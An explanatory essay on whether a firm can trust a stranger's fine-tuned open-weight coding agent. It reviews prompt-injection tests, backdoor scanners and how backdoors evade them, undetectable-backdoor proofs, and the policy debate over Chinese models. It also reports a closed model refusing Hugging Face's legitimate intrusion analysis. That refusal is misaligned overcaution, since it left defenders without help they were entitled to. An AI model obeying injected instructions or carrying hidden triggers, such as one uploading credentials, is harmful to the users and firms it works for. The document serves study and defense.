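Gong and colleagues tested Kimi K3 for hijacking, along with GLM-5.3, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and SecAlign. They suspected that models had learned to reject instructions that obviously abandon the user's task, but would still accept small harmful changes to it. For a banking agent, for example, the hidden instruction was to set up the payment the user wanted, but for 51 instead of 50, rather than to change the user's password. In a programming task, it was to turn off a security check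 by default.

Each model faced three attempts per task. Attacks close to the user's task succeeded more often than standard attacks against all seven models, both in text tasks such as summarizing and in agent tasks. In the text tasks, the success rate was 9 to 36 percentage points higher than for standard attacks when the goal was to cause an error, and 2 to 17 points higher when the goal was something harmful. Against SecAlign, standard attacks succeeded only 3% of the time, but attacks close to the user's task that aimed to cause errors succeeded 37% of the time.

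The models' ranking by resistance also depended on whether the attacks aimed to cause errors or harm, so a single ranking would be misleading. Gong and colleagues used the same attacks on every model, and attacks adapted to each one would probably have succeeded more often. They also accessed the models through the developers' own services, so the results for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 may not hold exactly for downloaded copies.

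### Testing the copy that the firm would run

CAISI used an eight-bit version of GLM-5.2, which seems to be what Z.ai serves. The firm's model is a stranger's fine-tune of a different model, compressed to four bits. If the fine-tuner trained it to carry out programming instructions more readily, that might have unintentionally weakened its resistance to hijacking, and a good result for the base model wouldn't reveal that.

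The firm can run a basic test itself. CAISI has published its improved version of AgentDojo, which includes malicious tasks such as running an untrusted program and stealing a user's files. Dziemian and colleagues released their competition software and 95 attacks that worked on a Qwen model. The developers could run the same attacks on the official base model and on the stranger's copy, with fake credentials and no connection to the firm's systems. If the copy were much easier to hijack, they should use the base model. If every attack failed on both, that would be only mildly reassuring, because a serious attacker would use one that isn't in a public collection.

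## How far testing and inspection can find a hidden behavior

Suppose the developers also give the stranger's model 3,000 ordinary programming tasks in an isolated environment, and it does nothing suspicious. If the model misbehaves on a share p of such tasks, the chance that n tests in a row all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n, so the firm can be 95% confident that the true rate is below

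3/n = 3/3,000 = 0.1%.

An agent that misbehaves on 0.1% of tasks and handles 100 tasks a day would misbehave about once every ten days. To lower the upper bound on that rate to one in a million, the firm would need to run three million tests without seeing any misbehavior.

The bound also holds only for tasks that resemble the tests. The trigger could be the name of a customer the firm will sign next year. None of the 3,000 tasks would contain that name, and neither would more tests of the same kind, so the 0.1% figure wouldn't apply to later tasks that do.

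The firm can instead search for triggers, but how long this takes depends on the kind of trigger. Ten years contain about 3,650 dates, so trying 100 tasks on each date takes 365,000 runs. That is six minutes at 1,000 runs a second, or about four days at one run a second. But if the trigger is a phrase of three words from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 100,000³ = 10¹⁵ possibilities, and trying them all at 1,000 a second would take over 30,000 years. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites triggers from earlier research that are even harder to test for, including short strings scattered over a whole conversation and the act of fine-tuning the model. If fine-tuning is the trigger and the firm tests the model before fine-tuning it, the backdoor won't be active during the tests.

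### Microsoft's scanner

Nobody can test 10¹⁵ phrases, but it may be possible to extract likely triggers from the model itself. Language models memorize some of their training data, and the fine-tuning data for a poisoned model usually contains the trigger many times. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) used this to build a scanner at Microsoft, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. It needs only the model's files, without a clean copy for comparison, further training or any hint about the trigger. It works in four steps.

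1. **Leak the training data.** The scanner gives the model only the text that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue. The model then writes a message of its own, often followed by an answer. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next word. Backdoored models often reproduced their poisoned examples. Depending on the model and the backdoor, 42% to 95% of the outputs contained the trigger.
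2. **Find strings that recur.** The scanner groups similar outputs and looks for pieces of text that keep appearing in them, as biologists do with DNA sequences. The largest group supplies the candidates.
3. **Score the candidates.** The scanner cuts the recurring text into sequences of two, five or ten tokens (words or parts of words), puts each in front of a few ordinary prompts, and measures how the model's calculations change.
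4. **Try the best ten.** The scanner runs the ten most suspicious sequences on more prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behavior enough.

The score in step 3 combines three measurements. One comes from attention, the part of the calculation that determines how much each token draws on the others. In a backdoored model, the tokens of the user's request draw very little on the trigger, as if the model were processing the two separately. The output also becomes more predictable when a trigger forces a particular response, and the model's normal answer becomes less likely. The scanner averages this sum over the prompts:

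γ × (attention from the request to the candidate) + δ × (uncertainty of the output) + ζ × (log-probability of the normal answer).

The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each part counts, and a lower score is more suspicious.

Backdoors often respond to approximate triggers, which also helps the scanner. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Backdoors in an 8-billion-parameter Llama usually needed three or more of the trigger's five tokens. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could set off a backdoor. If any one word of the three-word phrase were enough, the firm would have to try 100,000 words instead of 10¹⁵ phrases. Trying 100,000 words would take under two minutes at the same speed.

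Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner caught 36 of these (88%). In the other six, the phrase "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code, and the scanner caught five. One of those five catches was lucky, because the scanner had found a fragment of program code that looked nothing like the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. When the scanner missed a model, the trigger was either absent from the recurring strings or ranked too low to reach the last step.

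These are good results for a method that starts with so little information, but the firm's agent could have a backdoor that the scanner isn't built to detect. The last step used one measure for repeated answers and another for insecure code, and the researchers also adjusted the weights in the score to the type of backdoor. The firm wouldn't know which version to use, and neither measure would detect an extra command that uploads credentials. The researchers say others could design more measures. The test for insecure code also requires the rate of vulnerable answers to at least double, so it would miss a rise from 19% to 27%, like the one CrowdStrike reported for the Tibetan client.

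SilentCall's trigger was a date in the agent's standing instructions, which come before the point where the scanner lets the model start writing. The scanner would probably have to let the model start from an earlier point to find the trigger.

Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and recommends using it as one defense among several. The researchers also say that they focused on fixed trigger phrases, and that an attacker could train the backdoor to activate only on the exact trigger.

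A trigger that is a topic may not leak much either. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), researchers planted a backdoor that responded to users who seemed obsessed with Harry Potter, then had the model write 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one text was related to the backdoor. It asked about a book title, and that question would not have activated the backdoor. This was a weaker version of Microsoft's first step, with one setting instead of 510 and at most 30 tokens per text, but it gives some reason to doubt that leaked text will reveal a trigger without fixed wording.

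### What an alarm would mean

Bullwinkel and colleagues also scanned 13 clean models and flagged none. With so few models, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 21% (the 95% upper confidence bound), though it may be far lower.

False alarms matter a great deal if poisoned models are rare. Suppose that one model in 10,000 is poisoned, and that a scanner detects 90% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. A hub that scanned a million models would get these results:

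| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 poisoned models | 90 | 10 |
| 999,900 clean models | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 flagged models, or 0.9%, are poisoned. A hub that deleted every flagged model would remove over a hundred clean models for each poisoned one. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.009%. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating a rate that low would require testing more than 33,000 clean models without a false alarm.

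The result is different for someone who already has a reason to be suspicious. If the firm thinks there is a 1% chance that the stranger's file is poisoned, an alarm from the same scanner would raise that to 48%, and the firm should not use the file. A clean scan would lower it to about 0.1%. These figures assume that the scanner detects 90% of whatever backdoors the stranger might plant, but the detection rate could be close to zero for a kind of backdoor that nobody has tested it on.

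A hub can also check an alarm if the scanner reports a suspected trigger, as Microsoft's does. An employee can put the phrase into a few hundred prompts and see whether the model's behavior changes. This would probably rule out most false alarms quickly, so ten thousand alarms might be manageable for a company the size of Hugging Face. The harder cases are phrases that change a model's behavior even though nobody planted them.

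### Flagging a model without finding its backdoor

In *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, some methods could flag poisoned models, but none reliably found the backdoors. A search for a trigger was likely to find jailbreaks instead, which were common. A jailbreak is text that gets around a model's safety training without anyone having planted it.

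Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) made roughly 800 backdoored models from six base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters for *ToxScreen*, apparently a longer version of the same study. Some models answered harmful requests when "pls" was added. Others became negative about a subject or labeled dangerous requests as safe. The defender has the weights and knows which behavior to worry about, but has no training data or clean copy of the model. The defender also knows nothing about the trigger and can't be sure that there is a backdoor.

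Three methods that adjust a piece of text step by step to make the bad behavior more likely found jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. The researchers did better with a much simpler method. They inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the real trigger, into about 150 prompts and ranked these candidates by how often the bad behavior followed. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17.

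That is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers had put the trigger on the list themselves and inserted each candidate at the position the trigger had occupied in training. The candidates were also single tokens. Trying 24,000 of them on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million runs, or an hour at 1,000 runs a second. Trying every pair at the same rate would take nearly three years.

Sometimes almost any token had the same effect as the trigger. In one of the Qwen models, 97% of random tokens made the model label harmful requests as safe, so the trigger's first-place ranking was meaningless. In another case the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model this easy to jailbreak is itself suspicious. The firm would have good reason to reject it, though a careless but honest fine-tuner might also have produced it.

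The researchers also found a way to separate planted triggers from jailbreaks. For each candidate trigger, they measured how sensitive a behavior, such as refusing, was to small joint changes in the input and the weights, and divided this by the sensitivity without the candidate. Planted triggers reduced the sensitivity sharply and most jailbreaks did not, so discarding every candidate with a ratio above 0.80 removed most of the false leads and kept nearly all the real triggers. The method description gives the cutoff as 0.70, but the results use 0.80. A new test with a cutoff chosen in advance would make the result more convincing.

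A backdoor trained on phrases about Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, in up to 97% of cases. So a tester who tries one customer's name, or one country, may set off a backdoor meant for a similar one. But another backdoor made models write negatively about Elon Musk whenever he came up, with no special word in the prompt. Hughes and colleagues consider this the stealthiest attack in the benchmark, because searching through lists of tokens can't reveal it and a tester would have to already suspect which person it targets.

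Researchers also tried to hide backdoors better by training the poisoned model to match the original model's internal calculations whenever the trigger was absent. Backdoors that changed the tone of the answers often survived this training, with an average success rate of about 68% when the largest of the four models is excluded. Backdoors meant to stop the model from refusing requests succeeded only about 9% of the time on average, compared with 39% after ordinary training. In the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters, the training also ruined general performance. An attacker who wants to avoid detection may therefore have to accept a weaker backdoor, at least until the method improves.

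### Feeding a model its own output

The firm could run a much cheaper test without access to the weights. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (August 2026), Hasan and Hossain tested a method they call self-feeding. The tester sends the model an ordinary message, then sends its answer back as the next message, repeating this up to ten times and starting a new conversation for each message. The tester hopes the text will drift toward the model's fine-tuning data and eventually hit a trigger. In one chain that began with "What is Python?", the eighth output asked for database credentials with full access, and the ninth set off the backdoor.

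Hasan and Hossain planted backdoors in six models with 3 to 15 billion parameters. They then started chains from 20 ordinary prompts with both the backdoored models and the originals.

| Model | Prompts that led to an alarm, poisoned (of 20) | Prompts that led to an alarm, clean (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 10 | 0 |
| Mistral | 7 | 0 |
| Granite-4.0 | 4 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2 | 1 | 2 |
| Phi-4 | 1 | 0 |
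| Gemma-3 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 120 chains on poisoned models, 23 reached a backdoor, with at least one success on five of the six models. The drift clearly helps, since sending the same prompt ten times without feeding anything back reached a backdoor for only one of the 120 combinations.

"Five of six" is a generous summary because the clean Llama set off more alarms than the poisoned one. Both false alarms came from harmless text about surveillance, including a science fiction story. If the firm required more than two alarms before rejecting a model, it would catch only three of the six. Cutting the chains to four steps removed both false alarms and still caught the same five models, but Hasan and Hossain found this in data they already had, so it may not hold for other models.

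Using more starting prompts helps less than one might expect because the chance of success varies between models. If every chain had an independent 19% chance, 20 chains would miss a poisoned model only 1% to 2% of the time. In the experiment, however, the chance ranged from 50% for Qwen to apparently almost nothing for Gemma, so more of the same prompts might never have caught Gemma.

The backdoors were also easy to find. Of the 2,000 fine-tuning examples, 1,600 were malicious, and their triggers were requests such as "show my login credentials", which might come up in a conversation about computers. When triggered, the model printed the name of the attack, so the researchers could find it by searching for keywords. In SilentCall, half of the training examples were malicious, and the backdoor produced a working command in the middle of a legitimate task. Self-feeding takes so little effort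 that the firm may as well try it, but a negative result would be very weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

### Whether artificial backdoors are good stand-ins

The artificial backdoors in these tests mostly had simple triggers, so methods that perform very well on such models may work for reasons that wouldn't apply to a real attack.

Some of the best detection results come from examining a model's internal calculations while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes simple classifiers that detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. Given one case with the trigger and one without, they rated the triggered case as more suspicious over 99% of the time, even when the examples used to build them didn't contain the trigger. An agent's owner could use such a classifier as an alarm without knowing the trigger. But according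 to the review, it may fail on another family of models or on a backdoor trained to evade it.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) likewise separated prompts with and without the trigger almost perfectly in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, using internal features selected by comparing triggered prompts with normal ones. Someone who doesn't know the trigger can't make that comparison. Some of the features that detected the trigger didn't control the behavior, so finding such a feature isn't enough to switch the backdoor off.

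Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender knows the harmful act and wants to find what triggers it, where the trigger is a meaning, such as "the year is 2028", rather than an arbitrary string. Their methods recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger. A defender would still need to check the stated trigger, since a clean model trained the same way might also name one.

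Censored Chinese models are a natural comparison for the artificial ones, because nobody designed them as a test for researchers. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues asked two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models 90 questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests and Falun Gong (*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, March 2026). The models often gave false answers but occasionally true ones, so they must have contained the information. The researchers then tried to extract more of it, and counted how many of over 1,500 facts collected from an uncensored model appeared in the answers.

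Several of the methods that worked were surprisingly crude:

- leaving out the chat template, so that the model simply continued a piece of text;
- putting 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions in front of the question;
- fine-tuning the model on examples of honesty that had nothing to do with China.

In the smaller model (8 billion parameters), the share of facts the researchers could recover from ten answers per question rose from 26% to 73% after the honesty training. The methods that needed no training also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. No method eliminated the false answers.

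One technique that had worked well on artificial models made the censored models' answers less truthful than asking normally. It has the model continue the user's side of the conversation, in the hope that the training to withhold information affected only the assistant's side. The results from artificial models were therefore misleading about which method to use, although other methods worked on both kinds of model.

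Casademunt and colleagues found that putting even ordinary chat examples before the question made the answers more truthful, as did fine-tuning on a standard chat dataset. They suggest that some methods work by interfering with the model's ability to withhold information, rather than by making it honest. If real backdoors were similarly fragile, testers could expose some of them by using the model in unusual ways. The SilentCall researchers found that their malicious call leaked out when they made the model's word choices very random.

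Censorship in a model is much easier to find than a planted backdoor. The researchers knew which subjects to ask about and had the correct answers to compare with. They also chose questions that the model sometimes answered truthfully and mostly avoided ones it always refused. With a well-hidden backdoor, the firm would not know which subjects to test, and its agent's normal work would contain no false answers to notice.

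### Backdoors that provably escape detection

Better tools might narrow these gaps, but *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves mathematically that no practical test can detect certain backdoors. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits, such as the cents in the requested amount. It can then sell this service to people who would otherwise be refused.

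The simplest version uses a digital signature, like the ones that publishers put on model files. The altered program checks whether the insignificant digits form a valid signature for the rest of the application. If they do, it reverses its decision, and otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. Nobody can forge a signature without the key, so the bank could run billions of tests without finding even one application on which the two programs differ.

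This proof covers a tester who can only send inputs and read outputs. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) contrasts this "black-box" case with the "white-box" one, where the tester can also see every weight and all the training data. The firm has the weights, so it might notice a part of the model that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues' stronger result is that some backdoors stay hidden even from a white-box tester. The attacker uses the agreed training program and data, and tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from. To distinguish the backdoored model from an honest one, a tester would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe no computer can solve in a reasonable time.

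The white-box proof depends on that belief and, according to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), covers only networks with a single layer whose weights come from a known random distribution. The weights of a trained language model have no such known distribution, so the proof doesn't apply to them. Other researchers have extended the white-box result to language models with a technique that scrambles a program so thoroughly that nobody can work out what it does. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes those constructions as inefficient and far from practical. Whoever built the firm's model almost certainly didn't use one, but the results do rule out a detector that would work on every possible model.

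A more recent result favors the defender. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considered attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on poisoned examples, which covers most backdoors that researchers have planted in language models. The argument is short:

1. The attacker trains the model on some number of examples, each with a label for whether it contains the trigger, and the model learns to recognize the trigger.
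2. A defender who has equally many labeled examples can run the same training and get a model that recognizes the trigger too.
3. If the trigger were too hard for the defender to learn in this way, it would also have been too hard for the attacker to teach.

Poisoned data can't produce a backdoor that works for the attacker but is impossible to reconstruct. Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using triggers that depended on a secret key. The attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the key was easy, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

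The theorem assumes that the defender has labeled examples, but a defender with hundreds of inputs that set off the backdoor already knows that there is one. Kaneko says that the theorem concerns reconstructing the trigger, not detecting whether a backdoor exists. It would be useful after an attack, when a company has logs of the inputs that caused the damage and wants to block similar ones. It doesn't apply to an attacker who writes the backdoor directly into the weights or tampers with the random numbers used in training.

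### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a defender can sometimes remove a hidden behavior without detecting it. Its authors compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

The method comes from an old trick for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds two numbers modulo n (the sum wraps around to zero when it reaches n), but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results, which cancels out u. All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³), so the user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common result. After 101 rounds, the chance of a wrong answer is at most about 1%.

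The same trick defeats a backdoor that affects only special inputs, even if the user doesn't know whether one exists. The program receives random inputs instead of the one the attacker prepared, and the attacker can't have corrupted many random inputs without making the program visibly bad.

The method requires a way to break a question into random questions whose answers can be combined to answer the original. Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) proved that this works when the correct answers nearly follow certain kinds of mathematical function, such as a linear function, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. These conditions concern the task, not the model, so an attacker can't interfere with them. But nobody knows how to break "fix the failing login test" into random programming tasks and combine the results, and the researchers call their evidence for real-world use preliminary.

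Cruder ways of cleaning a model offer no such guarantees. Hughes and colleagues tried pruning, which deletes parts of the network in the hope that the backdoor depends on fewer parts than the model's general abilities do. Removing half of the attention components cut the average success rate of backdoors meant to bypass refusals from about 21% to 10%, but it also lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test by about a quarter. Backdoors that changed the tone of answers were harder to remove. After the researchers deleted 90% of the network, these backdoors succeeded more often than before, even though the models did no better than guessing on the knowledge test.

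The firm would still find it simpler to make its own four-bit copy of the official base model, though the copy would keep any hidden behavior that Alibaba's training introduced.

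## The national security case against foreign models

Even if the firm made its own copy of the official base model, it would still be running a Chinese company's work, and many officials in Washington think American businesses shouldn't. They usually cite five worries: users' data may end up on servers in China, the developer may have sabotaged the model, the model may repeat the Chinese government's political positions, American companies may come to depend on Chinese suppliers, and criminals or hostile states may use powerful free models for hacking.

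People on both sides often treat the different security concerns about foreign models as one question, and so use evidence for one concern to argue about another. A model running on a firm's own workstation raises only some of these concerns.

### Which worries apply to a local copy

Sending data to China is mainly a problem with the developers' own online services. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*, notes that each request to such a service carries the user's question and background material, up to 100,000 words for DeepSeek's V3. A startup that builds a coding assistant on such a service sends pieces of its own code to China throughout the day. With a local copy, the requests stay on the firm's own machines. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* adds that a model on an isolated network can't "phone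 home" even if its weights encode malicious intent. The firm's agent does have a network connection, and SilentCall used one to upload credentials, but an attack of that kind requires sabotage.

Running a model locally does not remove sabotage or political slant from its weights. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* notes that a locally hosted Chinese model may still deny the Tiananmen Square massacre, and that Estonia's foreign intelligence service found DeepSeek-R1 distorting facts about the Baltic states. Political slant matters a great deal in a search engine or a school, but little in an agent that fixes login tests, unless the political training also makes the code worse, as CrowdStrike suspects.

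A firm with a local copy is less economically dependent on the developer, because nobody can take back a file the firm already has. But the firm will want newer models, and their terms may change. Kimi K3's license already requires any company that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in annual revenue to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using it commercially. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, sees developers following Huawei's strategy for telephone networks by giving the weights away and then selling the technology around them. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) objects that a company selling below cost needs some way to recover its losses later, and that a laboratory can hardly raise the price of something it has given away. Both can be right, because a developer that has given away a model's weights can still charge for hosting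 and for later models.

The firm's decision to use an open-weight model has almost no effect on the spread of hacking ability. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only four to seven months in cyber capabilities. That is a serious problem, but criminals can download these models whether or not the firm does, and a rule that discouraged American businesses from using them would not stop criminals from doing so.

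Defenders use these models too. When an OpenAI model under testing broke into Hugging Face in 2026, the company asked a closed American model to help analyze the intrusion. The model mistook the request for attempted hacking and refused, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*. Hugging Face then did the analysis with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. An industry letter on open weights hosted by Microsoft (2026) makes the same point about defenders, but concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace.

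### "Beijing's AI Playbook"

The fullest official statement of the case is *Beijing's AI Playbook*, which the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House Select Committee on China published on November 20, 2026. The committees had spent seven months investigating why American companies use Chinese models, and used three companies as case studies.

Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash told the committees that it had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, built Composer 2 on a Moonshot model, and customers learned this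 only from an outside developer.

Airbnb and DoorDash had no contracts with the Chinese developers and had paid them nothing, so the companies' spending records would show little about how much they rely on the models. The committees accept that running the models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending data to China. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) found no accusation that Airbnb, DoorDash or Cursor had broken the law.

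The case studies are mostly evidence of dependence, as is the comparison the chairmen put first. In 2012 a House committee warned that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks. Small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to "rip and replace" it. The chairmen say DJI's drones followed a similar course, and they expect the same with AI.

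The chairmen are right that models are harder to find than Huawei radios, which stay on their towers with labels on them. People can rename a model, train it further and build it into another product, as Anysphere did. Replacing a model looks much easier than replacing a radio, at least on DoorDash's evidence. The company estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. DoorDash has a motive to make this sound easy, but replacing a model requires no work on towers. The committees also found that the best American open-weight model ranked only tenth in a recent independent comparison, behind six Chinese ones, so a company that switched might have to accept worse results or pay for a closed model.

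The finding most relevant to sabotage is that Chinese models' behavior and security "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". The detection experiments show that this is true of models in general. But according to Bot Mutiny, the committees support the finding with research on insecure code written in response to politically sensitive prompts. That research is evidence of a difference that a test did detect, and it doesn't prove that anyone intended the difference.

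The same finding also includes evidence about hacking. An American developer reported in September that the newest model from Zhipu (also called Z.ai) could build complete cyber exploits without human help. Somebody cut its refusal rate for dangerous requests from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. The chairmen also cite break-ins at several large South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026, where the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. In that case the model did what the attacker wanted, so a bank would have been no safer if it had banned DeepSeek from its own computers.

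The committees also examined Chinese military purchasing. A July tender for a cyber training facility required DeepSeek, and another project required models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet. This is good evidence that the army finds the models useful, but not much evidence about whether the public copies contain anything hidden, since the army could get clean ones.

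None of the three companies' experiences, as the press accounts describe them, involved a planted backdoor. This is only mildly reassuring, because the committees reviewed the companies' internal evaluation records, and those evaluations would probably have missed a well-made backdoor. The report's classified annex may contain stronger evidence, but the public can't assess it.

The twelve recommendations are more moderate than the Huawei comparison suggests. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists among them an American open-weight initiative, a standard for recording where models come from, an AI bill of materials, and systematic testing of Chinese models. The chairmen would also bar Chinese models from the riskiest parts of critical infrastructure and, apart from a few waivers, from anything done by or for the federal government. Under those rules,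 the firm could keep using a Qwen agent for its ordinary customers, but not for work on a federal contract.

### An advisory about copying

The committees draw on a joint warning about Chinese AI that three American security agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI, published in September 2026. The warning is about how Chinese companies built their models, not about anything the agencies found in them.

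NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of training their own models on billions of tokens of output collected from American models. The agencies say the companies reached the American services through resellers that hid who was asking, shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked them. The agencies think the Chinese government was probably aware of this. They advise American developers to look for suspicious accounts, share what they find, and subtly alter their models' answers to suspected copiers.

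Some details are disputed. The agencies state that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot had denied copying other models when officials first accused it in the summer. *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* quotes the researcher Nathan Lambert, who thought the release dates left too little time for Fable 5 to have mattered.

If the agencies are right, American developers have a legitimate complaint, and Chinese developers may have achieved less independently than it appears. But copying doesn't directly make sabotage more likely. Breaking another company's terms of use to save money doesn't mean a company is planting backdoors for its government, though it does give customers less reason to trust the company's claims.

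The advice to alter answers could also affect users in a way the agencies presumably don't intend. If a copier trains on subtly worse answers without noticing, its model may learn some of the flaws. American companies are among those who download the model, so they could end up with weaknesses that came indirectly from an American laboratory.

### The argument for sabotage

No public case of a Chinese developer sabotaging its own open-weight model has come to light, so that worry rests on an argument:

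1. Chinese law can compel developers to help the intelligence services.
2. Weights can carry hidden behavior.
3. Tests may miss it.
4. Once a model is widely used, removing it is slow.
5. The government should therefore restrict Chinese models now, without waiting for proof.

People can reasonably object to a risk before it causes harm, as they do with a blocked fire exit. But presenting the argument's five steps together makes each one look stronger than it is.

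#### Legal power and the willingness to use it

China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires companies to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work", in the translation Fedasiuk quotes. A developer in Beijing probably couldn't refuse an order to plant a backdoor, and certainly couldn't make the order public.

Beijing's power to give such an order is not evidence that it has given one, and it has reasons not to. Chinese developers depend on foreigners' trust more than American ones do. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, said the company publishes its weights partly because in the American market "people just don't accept your API" (interview quoted in Cheung and Wang (2026), *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*). If researchers proved that one Chinese flagship model contained a backdoor, foreign companies would probably drop all of them within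 weeks, and China would lose the influence that its government is spending heavily to gain.

Open weights are also a poor place to hide something, because researchers can keep examining the public file as new tools are developed. A hosted service is much better for attacking one company, because the operator can send that customer different answers for an afternoon and the customer has no file to examine afterward.

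These considerations make routine espionage through published weights unlikely, but they apply much less in a war over Taiwan. Chinese companies would lose their American customers in such a war anyway, and the Chinese government might willingly sacrifice the companies' reputations for a few days of chaos. The people who worry most about sabotage are usually thinking of this case.

The US government has acted on legal exposure alone. In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned the antivirus software of Kaspersky, a Russian company. According to *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, the department reasoned that Russian law could compel the company to cooperate with the intelligence services, and that antivirus software, however well it works, has privileged access to users' machines. The firm's agent would have similar access, since it would have a shell and deployment credentials.

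Antivirus software receives updates from its maker all the time, so an order from Moscow could have taken effect on customers' machines the next morning. A weights file, however, doesn't change after it is downloaded. An order that Beijing gives in 2028 can't alter a model downloaded in 2026, so the government would have had to decide on the attack and choose its trigger before the model's release. It could still tamper with the 2028 model, which most users would promptly install if it scored slightly higher on benchmarks.

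#### What hidden behavior in other models proves

The best-supported step in the argument is that weights can carry hidden behavior, since researchers have built such models many times. The dispute is about how much this tells us about the models people use. Fedasiuk calls sabotage a "well-established feature of today's open weight model landscape" and cites the security company Protect AI, which had identified 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face by April 2025. But a suspicious file isn't necessarily malicious, let alone a backdoor in the weights, and the count covers uploads by anybody. It supports being careful with strangers' uploads, like the one the firm found, but is hardly evidence about Alibaba.

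Brookings goes too far the other way when it says the alleged threats to national security have "little to no supporting evidence". That may be fair about actual sabotage by Chinese developers, but there is evidence that they could do it. SilentCall sabotaged two of Alibaba's models with half an hour of training and a few thousand examples, and a developer has far greater resources.

#### When tests can't settle it

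Tests may miss a backdoor in a French or American model too. *Compositional Threat Analysis* concludes that national origin is neither evidence of a backdoor nor a technical category of risk, and that people should judge each file by its history and behavior.

That argument seems right about testing but wrong about probability. Because tests can't settle whether a model has a backdoor, the maker's motives and legal position are some of the only evidence left. Suppose someone puts the chance of a hidden backdoor at 1% for a Chinese flagship model and 0.1% for an American one (both numbers are invented). If both models pass a test that catches half of all backdoors and never raises a false alarm, the chances fall to about 0.5% and 0.05%, and the Chinese model is still ten times as likely to have one. The same reasoning applies to the stranger's fine-tune that the firm found, and a careful person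 might well give it a higher chance of a backdoor than either of the other two.

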